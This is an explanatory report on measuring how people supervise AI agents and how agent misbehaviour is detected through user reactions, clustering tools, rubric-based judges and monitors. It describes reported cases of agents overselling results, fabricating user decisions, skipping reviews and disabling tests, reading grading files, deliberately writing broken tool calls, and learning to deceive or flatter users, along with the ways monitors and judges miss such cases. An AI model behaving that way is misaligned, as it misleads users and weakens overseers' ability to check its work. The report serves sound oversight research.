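or 41% more actions for an expert than for a novice. Much of the original gap therefore reflects the work and the people rather than a greater willingness to delegate. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so the result also says little about what happens as someone gets used to the agent.

The study doesn't report approvals or interruptions, so it can't be used to extend the February curves. It also leaves out sessions without a conversation, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". Many of these sessions run inside automated software. If companies move work from conversations to automated pipelines, statistics like these will miss the work with the least human supervision and may overstate how closely people supervise agents.

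### When automatic approval became the default

Many users had stopped approving each step before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to permit practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

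Users approved 97% of the remaining prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The testers' poor results make this likely, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% should be refused. The rate may have risen from 93% because users became less careful, the agent behaved better, or it asked about different things.

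Since 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A language-model classifier reviews potentially harmful actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

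Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task, and the safety system may flag different kinds of sessions in each mode.

Other companies are making similar changes. Cursor's automatic review blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and interrupts the user in about 7% of conversations.

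The new default makes Anthropic's earlier figures hard to compare with later ones. In February, a session with full automatic approval usually meant that someone had changed a setting, but now it may only mean that they kept the default. A beginner's first session can run without manual approval, so the difference between beginners and experienced users could disappear from the data even if nobody's attitude has changed. The approval rate for prompts now largely reflects people who chose to keep them. Interruptions may fall because the classifier blocks an action before the user can react. Turn lengths may also change because the agent no longer has to wait for answers.

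Anthropic could estimate the effect of the new default by using customers who didn't receive it straight away. Enterprise customers, for example, at first had to opt in. The calculation is

effect of the default = change among customers who switched − change among customers who did not

If interruptions rose from 7% to 10% of turns in the first group and from 7% to 8% in the second, the new default would account for two percentage points of the first group's increase. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful because large companies often set their own rules for agents. Keeping a small, randomly chosen group of new users on the old default would be more reliable.

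Outsiders can't run either comparison, because Anthropic holds the records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the results, since customers get more work out of an agent that rarely stops for approval. The collection by Baumann and colleagues is public and still growing, so other researchers can use it to look for changes after August. But it leaves out sessions in which the developer threw away all the agent's work, which may include many of the cases where supervision mattered most.

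## Whether users' reactions are a reliable sign of bad behaviour

Besides approving or interrupting an agent's actions, users write angry messages, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, rephrase their requests, or give up and leave. Developers can collect these reactions at almost no cost and use them to look for faults, choose between two versions of a model, or train the next one. A reaction that is reliable enough for finding faults can still be a poor guide for choosing or training a model.

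Most of the published evidence comes from chatbots. It probably overstates how reliable users' reactions are for agents, because a chatbot's user reads every reply, while an agent's user may see only the end of an hour's work.

### Searching where the mood worsens

Sheahan starts from the idea that people react when a model fails them, even if they can't tell what went wrong. Her method has three steps:

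1. Model judges read past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and pick out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. The judges look for anything ChatGPT did that might have caused the change, and quote the evidence.
3. Models group the diagnoses to show which faults recur.

Monitoring users' reactions doesn't require anyone to list the faults in advance. In one conversation that the judges flagged, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources. When the user questioned this, it insisted there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it admitted it couldn't do the work.

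Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to include violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The judges also detected known differences between models from the conversations alone. For example, they found that GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, which matched what users were writing on social media.

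The method depends on a capable judge. Sheahan asked three OpenAI models to rate the severity of faults from 0 to 7 and compared their ratings with labels from human experts. GPT-5 came closest to the experts, followed by o3, then o1. The models ranked in the same order on F1, a score that is high only if a judge finds most of the real faults and raises few false alarms. The better judges scored higher mainly because they missed fewer faults. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, had not been good enough for this work.

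### What the search misses

Sheahan gives the ratio between the two groups of conversations but not the underlying rates, so the figures in this table are invented. In this example, the mood worsens in 10% of 100,000 conversations, and ChatGPT is at fault in 2% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | ChatGPT at fault | ChatGPT not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mood worsens | 200 (wrong facts about an earthquake) | 9,800 (a correct refusal) |
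| Mood doesn't worsen | 900 (flattery the user enjoys) | 89,100 (a good answer) |

The method samples only the top row, so it cannot find 900 of the 1,100 faults (82%). It is still a better use of a judge's time than random sampling, because 2% of the conversations in the top row contain a fault, compared with 1.1% overall. But false alarms can easily outnumber the real cases. If the judge wrongly blamed ChatGPT in just 2% of the 9,800 top-row conversations where it had done nothing wrong, it would raise 196 false alarms, almost as many as the 200 faults there are to find.

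A fault can go without a complaint for several reasons, and the simplest is that most people don't comment on the answers they get. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older GPT models. In 82% of the messages, the user expressed no opinion of the previous answer, while 17% were negative and 1% were positive. These figures leave out anyone who left after a bad answer without writing again.

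Users also overlook faults, as the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment often did. Sheahan's judges did find some faults that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations flagged for another reason. One user wanted help rewriting messages that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT first advised against asking for money and then wrote the message anyway. The judge flagged the conversation because the begging messages themselves sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", and would have missed a scammer who wrote more calmly.

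Users' anger at correct behaviour seems to be a smaller problem for this kind of search. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection, in which people mostly try models out. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere. A judge that reads the conversation can also dismiss a complaint about a justified refusal.

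### Faults that users like

Some faults please the user, and these are the hardest to find from users' reactions. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They searched for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance because Claude agreed that strangers were persecuting the user or scripted every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

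The ratings also differed according to whether users recognised the harm. Approval was again above average where the record suggested that someone had come to believe something false. Users who believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to press thumbs-down on the chatbot that confirmed it. Approval was well below average where people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it.

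These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Experiments help to answer this. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and try to resolve it. In the study's 2025 preprint, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

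### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o to all ChatGPT users, after people in trials had liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score that training uses to make responses more or less likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

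The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users and compared ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which suggested that they liked it. A New York Times report, which Khaleej Times and The Star reprinted as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), adds that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily.

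OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some said this one felt slightly off. The release process had no test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression, and OpenAI launched the update based on the trial. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times report, the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If that is right, OpenAI knew about the fault and gave more weight to the approval figures. On either account, a few people who knew what to look for noticed something that did not show up in the trial's averages.

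The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that users complained about the new tone. By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from monitoring early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

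Users' reactions therefore masked the fault during the trial but later exposed it. One likely reason is that the trial averaged them. A model that pleases most people slightly more will get a better average score even if a minority finds it absurd, whereas a written complaint can describe what is wrong. Time may also have mattered, since praise that is pleasant at first may seem hollow after a few days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

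Complaints were not a complete safeguard either. In March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person had. The Times report treats these delighted messages as one of the first signs of trouble. Complaints later led OpenAI to reverse the April update, but the March version it restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

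OpenAI has since said it will block releases over behaviour problems even when trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let volunteers try some models early.

### When reactions become training data

Training on users' reactions creates a loop, because a model influences the people whose reactions will shape its successor. They get used to its manner, and those who dislike it may leave. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses such loops mathematically. In its opening example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A new model trained on the outcome will then seem to confirm the prediction.

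They write repeated retraining as

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

θ_t denotes the current model's parameters, D(θ_t) is the distribution of data that arises while that model is in use, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. Each new model is the one that would have had the smallest average loss on the data that arose while the previous model was in use.

As an invented example, let θ be a chatbot's level of flattery on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sets it to whatever level users currently reward most. People who have never used a flattering chatbot prefer 0.2, but they get used to what they receive, so the level they prefer under the current model is

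0.2 + 0.5 × θ_t

If the first version doesn't flatter at all, the next four have levels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. The level approaches 0.4, twice what users originally wanted. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes the model. A developer who looked only at reactions would see nothing wrong at that point, since the chatbot gives users exactly as much flattery as they reward. The reactions don't show that users' taste has shifted, or whether the flattery is bad for them.

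The result depends on how strongly users respond. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the level would climb to the maximum of 1. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β how quickly its slope can change. When the response is too strong, retraining may never settle, and in one of their examples it switches between two extremes for ever.

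The proof doesn't apply directly to chatbots. It requires a loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have, and it assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, although people's tastes also change for other reasons. The theory explains how the loop could hide a fault, but developers need experiments to measure the effect.

### From simulated users to real ones

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulation that training on user approval could teach a model to deceive and manipulate users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained small open models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on ratings from users played by other language models. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave poor ratings when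 they were told about it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

In simulated therapy conversations where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from background information about them. It encouraged them in habits such as drug use while giving everyone else sensible advice. Average approval would hardly reveal this. If approval rose from 40% to 90% among that 2% and stayed the same among the rest, overall approval would rise by one percentage point, and the developer would probably count that as an improvement.

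Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data, which improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. When they used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, the study can't show how many real users are exploitable.

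Companies have since published results from real products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether the user would react to a reply with a heart. They kept the rewards for helpfulness and safety and varied how much the predicted hearts counted. Users tried each version on at least a million prompts.

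| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still writing. Only about 0.1% of messages originally received a heart, so the preferences of a very small group changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone. The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

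Meta could predict these reactions well, with predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts correlating at 0.95 across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A developer can therefore forecast approval accurately and still not know whether the answers have improved. Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly reflects a positive tone and should not be the only basis for a release decision.

Users' complaints about correct refusals do little harm in a search for bad behaviour, but they can do a lot of harm in training. Meta's heart predictor sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering the data barely helped. Peng and colleagues measured the effect in reward models, which score answers during training. Their 186,000 examples included about 572 (0.3%) in which a user had objected to a justified refusal. The smaller of their two models preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in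 90.4% of test cases when they corrected the labels on those examples, but in only 28.5% when they did not.

Coding agents may get better feedback because their users are trying to finish a piece of work. In a trial of Cursor's Composer 1.5, training on user responses made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The model also learned to write broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor was discarding examples with broken calls instead of penalising them. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to cheat, so each such trick reveals a flaw in the training that developers can fix.

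This is convincing for tricks that annoy people, but an edit with a fault that nobody notices stays in the code and earns the same reward as a good one. The problem may grow as agents take on longer tasks. Cursor expects users to respond less often and to judge the complete result, which should make their verdicts clearer but gives them fewer chances to object to how the agent produced it.

Other reward signals can partly counteract the influence of user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people will prefer and to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to tempt Claude into distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Its choices were about as good as random picks. This is less worrying than the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it also means that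 this part of training gave little protection.

### Which uses the evidence supports

Users' reactions are most useful for choosing which sessions to inspect. If a complaint is mistaken, the developer has only read a session unnecessarily, and the judge can overrule the user. To find faults in the bottom row of the table, a developer also needs a random sample of sessions in which nobody complained. The emails of March 2025 and the Claude ratings are good reasons to add some sessions in which the user was unusually enthusiastic.

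Without that random sample, a developer can't tell from users' reactions how common a fault is. In the invented table, a developer who inspected only conversations with a worsening mood would estimate a rate of 2%, when the true rate is 1.1%. Sampling both rows and weighting each row's rate by its share of conversations would give the true rate.

Trends in users' reactions are hard to interpret. In conversations with Claude that users rated, the risk of distorted beliefs, values or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. Trends in how often users interrupt an agent are also hard to interpret, because people change how they supervise.

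Complaints deserve more weight than approval in decisions about a release. Many specific complaints about the same behaviour are a good reason to pause or reverse an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. High approval shows that people like a model, but people can like a model that behaves badly. Users in the GPT-4o trial liked a version that OpenAI then had to withdraw.

The evidence for training on users' reactions is weaker. Cursor and Meta both got more of the reactions they wanted, but their models also behaved in ways they didn't want. They had to look for this behaviour by other means, such as tracking how often the model edited code or reading its replies, so a developer who trains on reactions also needs checks that don't depend on them.

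Training can also make the search for faults less effective. OpenAI does not train models on the mood measure in Sheahan's method, and there is a practical reason not to. A model that learned to stop users from getting upset might do so by soothing them instead of making fewer mistakes. If this moved half of the 200 visible faults in the table to the row below, the search would find half as many faults, though the total would still be 1,100.

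## What language models find when they review agent records

Users do not react to most faults, so developers have to examine session records to find them. A busy product generates far more records than people could read, and language models now do most of the reading. One method is clustering, in which a model summarises every record and software groups similar summaries, so analysts can see patterns nobody had named in advance. The other is rubric-based judging, in which a model compares each record with a written definition of one behaviour, and the developer counts the matches.

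### Grouping similar records

Anthropic built a clustering system called Clio to learn how people used Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model notes a few attributes of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
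3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio discards small groups and uses another model to remove summaries that still contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines whether someone could still extract private details from a system like Clio.

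To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers gave it 19,476 invented conversations on known topics. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, while guessing would have got 5% right, though real conversations are probably messier. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clustering can expose a pattern that no single record would show. In one large group, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts and found a coordinated network producing spam. Clio protects users' privacy less in safety investigations like this than in research, because Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

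Clustering conversations can also reveal mistakes in other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers flagged harmless requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

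Anthropic released Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and soon afterward ran Clio on sessions that used it. *Enabling independent research* describes a more recent pilot, in which Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own analyses of about 250,000 conversations each from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the pilot covered only consumer plans, so it left out agents that companies run under business plans or through the API.

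Clio's clusters mostly describe what users ask for, so they provide little information about how an agent works. The tool in *Hodoscope* (2026) clusters the agent's actions instead. It splits each record into single actions, summarises them without the details of the task, and looks for kinds of action that are much more common in one group of agents than in another. A shortcut that every group takes equally often would therefore not stand out. The tool's developers used it to discover that agents on the coding benchmark Commit0 could recover the correct answers from the project's history, which had inflated the scores of five models.

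Clustering is poor at finding rare events, because one extreme case doesn't form a group. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent. A developer who wants to know how often a behaviour occurs has to define it and count the cases.

### Writing a rubric

In August 2026, Transluce, one of the assessors that OpenAI later signed up, published such a count for coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The paper covers about 8,600 sessions, some from the public SWE-chat collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. These were real sessions, so there was no test for the agents to recognise.

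The researchers took their idea of what to count from a Redwood Research post by Ryan Greenblatt, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes agents that try to look successful. Greenblatt often gives agents long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and he notes that this probably makes such behaviour more common in his work. His experience therefore couldn't show how common it is in ordinary use.

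After reading individual sessions, Transluce chose two behaviours, overselling and weakening review. An agent oversells when it leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better checked than the record supports. It weakens review, which Transluce calls "monitor evasion", when it reduces scrutiny of its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review or disabling tests.

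Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour, using a short description of the behaviour, annotated sessions, and finished rubrics for other behaviours. The researchers reviewed the drafts and rewrote parts by hand. Under the overselling rubric, the judge (Claude Opus 5) lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence of each one in the record, and decides whether a reasonable user would be misled. A claim can count as overselling even if the agent didn't intend to mislead anyone or corrected the claim later. The judge writes out its reasoning, then answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the behaviour occurred, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe.

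A case is severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production. In one severe case, a tool that should have collected a user's decisions returned sixteen blank answers. The agent made up the decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although the link was on a page the agent could not see without logging in.

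The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases that the judge had called severe, and revised the wording. They also compared the judge's answers with people's labels for a small set of sessions. Finally, for every severe finding, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the strongest argument that the behaviour had not occurred, then decide whether to overturn the finding. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

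Transluce designed these checks mainly to avoid false alarms. The second model reviewed only findings that the judge had already rated severe, so it could not recover any that the judge had missed.

### How often the judge found each behaviour

| Sessions | Behaviour | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Weakening review | 14.7% | 1.9% |
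| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Weakening review | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Only about one in 19 cases of overselling in the public sessions counted as severe, so a slightly different threshold for severity could change the 1.8% figure a great deal. The rates also depend heavily on whose sessions the judge reads. With the same judge and rubrics, overselling was six times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's. Transluce does not explain the gap, but its staff may set different tasks, use different models or have fewer formal review rules to break. Neither set of figures is a general rate for coding agents.

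In the severe cases of weakened review, the agents often seemed overeager to finish. Many reasoned that skipping a check was "pragmatic" because the change was small. In several cases, the agent did the coding itself, even though its scaffold included instructions to coordinate other agents and leave the coding to them.

### One developer's share of the cases

The 1.9% for severe weakening of review corresponds to about 95 of 4,990 public sessions. If these sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.3%. But 41 of the severe cases came from one developer. (Transluce's chart of cases by user adds up to only 76, and Transluce does not say where the others came from.)

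If this developer had never installed the logging tool, about 54 severe cases would remain, and the rate would be 1.1% for the same total number of sessions. If the collection had included a second developer like this one, there would be about 136 cases and a rate of 2.7%. Both rates lie outside the interval because the calculation treats the 41 sessions as independent evidence. They all come from one person's projects, with the same instructions and habits, so they are much weaker evidence about other developers than 41 cases from 41 people would be.

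Transluce suggests that this developer's sessions stand out because they contained explicit rules about code review. An agent can break a review rule only in a session that has one. If only a quarter of the public sessions had a check that the agent could weaken, the severe rate among those sessions would be about 7.6%. A company that introduced stricter review rules could therefore see its measured rate rise even if its agents behaved as before.

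A large share of SWE-chat comes from the logging company's own repository, which causes a similar problem. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a filtered part of the collection, where that repository would supply about 31 of every 100 randomly chosen sessions. The paper instead takes sessions from each repository in turn, up to four apiece, for a total of 100 sessions from 41 repositories. This sample better represents the range of projects, but a rate calculated from it would not describe the whole collection.

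### Why the models cannot be ranked

Transluce's judge found overselling in 54.5% of sessions with Sonnet 4.5, 34.5% with Opus 4.6 and 17.4% with Opus 4.7. These results suggest that newer Claude models may be more honest, but the Opus 4.7 figure is based on 8 of only 46 sessions. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

The main problem is that developers choose which model to use for each task, and larger samples would not solve it. Someone may give routine edits to a cheap model and a risky migration to an expensive one, or switch models halfway through a project. A difference in rates between models could therefore come entirely from the work they were given. The order of the models is also different for weakened review. Opus 4.6 has a higher rate (16.0%) than the older Sonnet 4.5 (10.7%), but Opus 4.6 accounts for almost four-fifths of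 the sessions, and its sessions may include most of those from the developer with 41 severe cases.

Transluce warns readers not to compare the models on these figures. A fair comparison would require each model to attempt the same tasks.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Since false alarms can easily outnumber real cases of a rare behaviour, a developer has to correct the judge's count. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean sessions that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines real cases and false alarms:

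observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct for errors in diagnosis, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating their false positive and false negative rates from a sample that people have labelled.

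Transluce gives neither error rate for its judge. If sensitivity were 80% and specificity 99%, an observed rate of 1.9% would imply a true rate of

(0.019 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.009 / 0.79 ≈ 1.1%

About 57 of the 4,990 sessions would contain a real case. The judge would catch 46 of them and raise 49 false alarms, so more than half of its findings would be wrong. This correction is separate from the problem of the single developer, although both calculations happen to give 1.1%.

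The answer changes quickly with the assumed specificity:

| Specificity | True rate if sensitivity is 80% | True rate if sensitivity is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 99.5% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 99.9% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

In the top row, false alarms alone would produce an observed rate of 2%. That is more than Transluce found, so the formula gives a negative number, which researchers normally report as zero. GPT-5.6 Sol challenged every severe finding, so specificity may well have been above 99%, in which case the true rate could be higher than 1.9%.

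Showing that a judge rarely raises false alarms takes a lot of human work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could tell if pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a specificity of 96.8%. That is good enough for common behaviours, but for one that occurs in 1% of sessions, a judge with the same specificity would raise at least three false alarms for every real case it caught. By the 3/n rule, people would have to check about 3,000 clean sessions and find no false alarms to show that they occur in fewer than one clean session in 1,000.

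The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check whether the log supported claims in agents' final reports. On 99 claims that they also checked by hand, Haiku caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 7 of 36 supported ones. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which here is about 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes about 4.6 points in the corrected rate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from Haiku's checks.

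A judge may also make more mistakes with one model's writing than with another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to exam questions and applied the same estimated error rates to both. In one case, the corrected result ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Correcting Transluce's figures by model would therefore require separate human labels for each model.

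### Omissions, missing context and consent

Omissions are harder for judges to detect than actions. If an agent reports that a change is ready to merge but never started the required reviews, the judge has to check the whole record to confirm that the reviews are missing. Transluce's larger judges could sometimes do this, but the researchers decided not to measure laziness because they could rarely prove that an agent had neglected something.

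A judge also can't treat every omission as a fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' final reports in SWE-chat mentioned about one in eleven actions. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A rubric therefore has to specify which omissions would mislead the user, and people may disagree about that.

Session records often lack the context needed to judge how serious a case was. Transluce's researchers could not always see the full code, so they often couldn't tell whether a skipped test mattered. They called a case severe only if they could prove it from the record alone, which probably lowers the rate of severe cases they report.

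The record may leave out some of what an agent does, such as the later activity of a program started by a recorded command. The system in *AgentSpy* (2026) runs agents in an isolated environment and logs what every program does on the computer and over the network. Among runs that passed all their tests, 18% included activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent had read the files used to grade it. A judge with only the ordinary record might have found nothing wrong with some of these runs.

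Tacit consent can instead make the count of violations too high. One agent in Transluce's study repeatedly merged changes by overriding the project's protections, and the user kept asking for more. The user may not have noticed, or may have been glad to skip the usual process. The rubric counts permission only if the user clearly knew what they were approving, so the judge may report a violation the user would have been happy to allow. The correction for judge error can't settle such cases, because it assumes the people labelling the sessions know the right answer.

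### Auditing the records that were not flagged

Reviewing the flagged sessions shows how many alarms were false, but not how many cases the judge missed. To estimate that, people need to read a random sample of the sessions it did not flag. The calculation is

missed cases ≈ unflagged sessions × (cases found in the audit / sessions audited)

Suppose reviewers confirm 46 of the 95 severe findings in the public sessions, then read 500 of the 4,895 unflagged sessions and find one more case. This suggests that the judge missed about 10 cases in all, which would bring the total to 56 and the true rate to 1.1%. The judge's sensitivity would be 46/56, or 82%.

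However, the audit found only one missed case, so the estimate of the total missed is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from almost none to about 54. If the audit had found no missed cases, the 3/n rule would still put the upper limit at about 29.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on sessions where mistakes are likely. In Transluce's data, these include about 640 sessions in which the judge found weakened review but did not call it severe. Reviewers would have to weight the results by group size, as with users' complaints. They would also still need to check some sessions that look entirely clean, because those would include any in which an agent hid its misbehaviour well.

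Human reviewers miss things too. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently checked 80 test conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with only eight in common. In most of the disagreements, one reviewer had missed a real defect. An audit by a single person will therefore probably underestimate how many defects the language model judge missed.

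### When the monitor finds nothing

OpenAI uses a language model to monitor the coding agents it uses internally. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026), the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read each session, including the chain of thought and tool outputs, within 30 minutes of its end. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level and passed them to people for review. It covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic.

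In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of records. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. It raised no alerts in real sessions at the highest level, which is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI said its agents could be too willing to work around restrictions to finish a task, and Transluce later found something similar. OpenAI also said it had seen no evidence of other motives.

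Fewer than one in 10,000 of OpenAI's records led to a moderate alert, whereas Transluce found a severe case of weakened review in about one in 50 public sessions. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behaved better, because the two organisations used different definitions, thresholds and judges.

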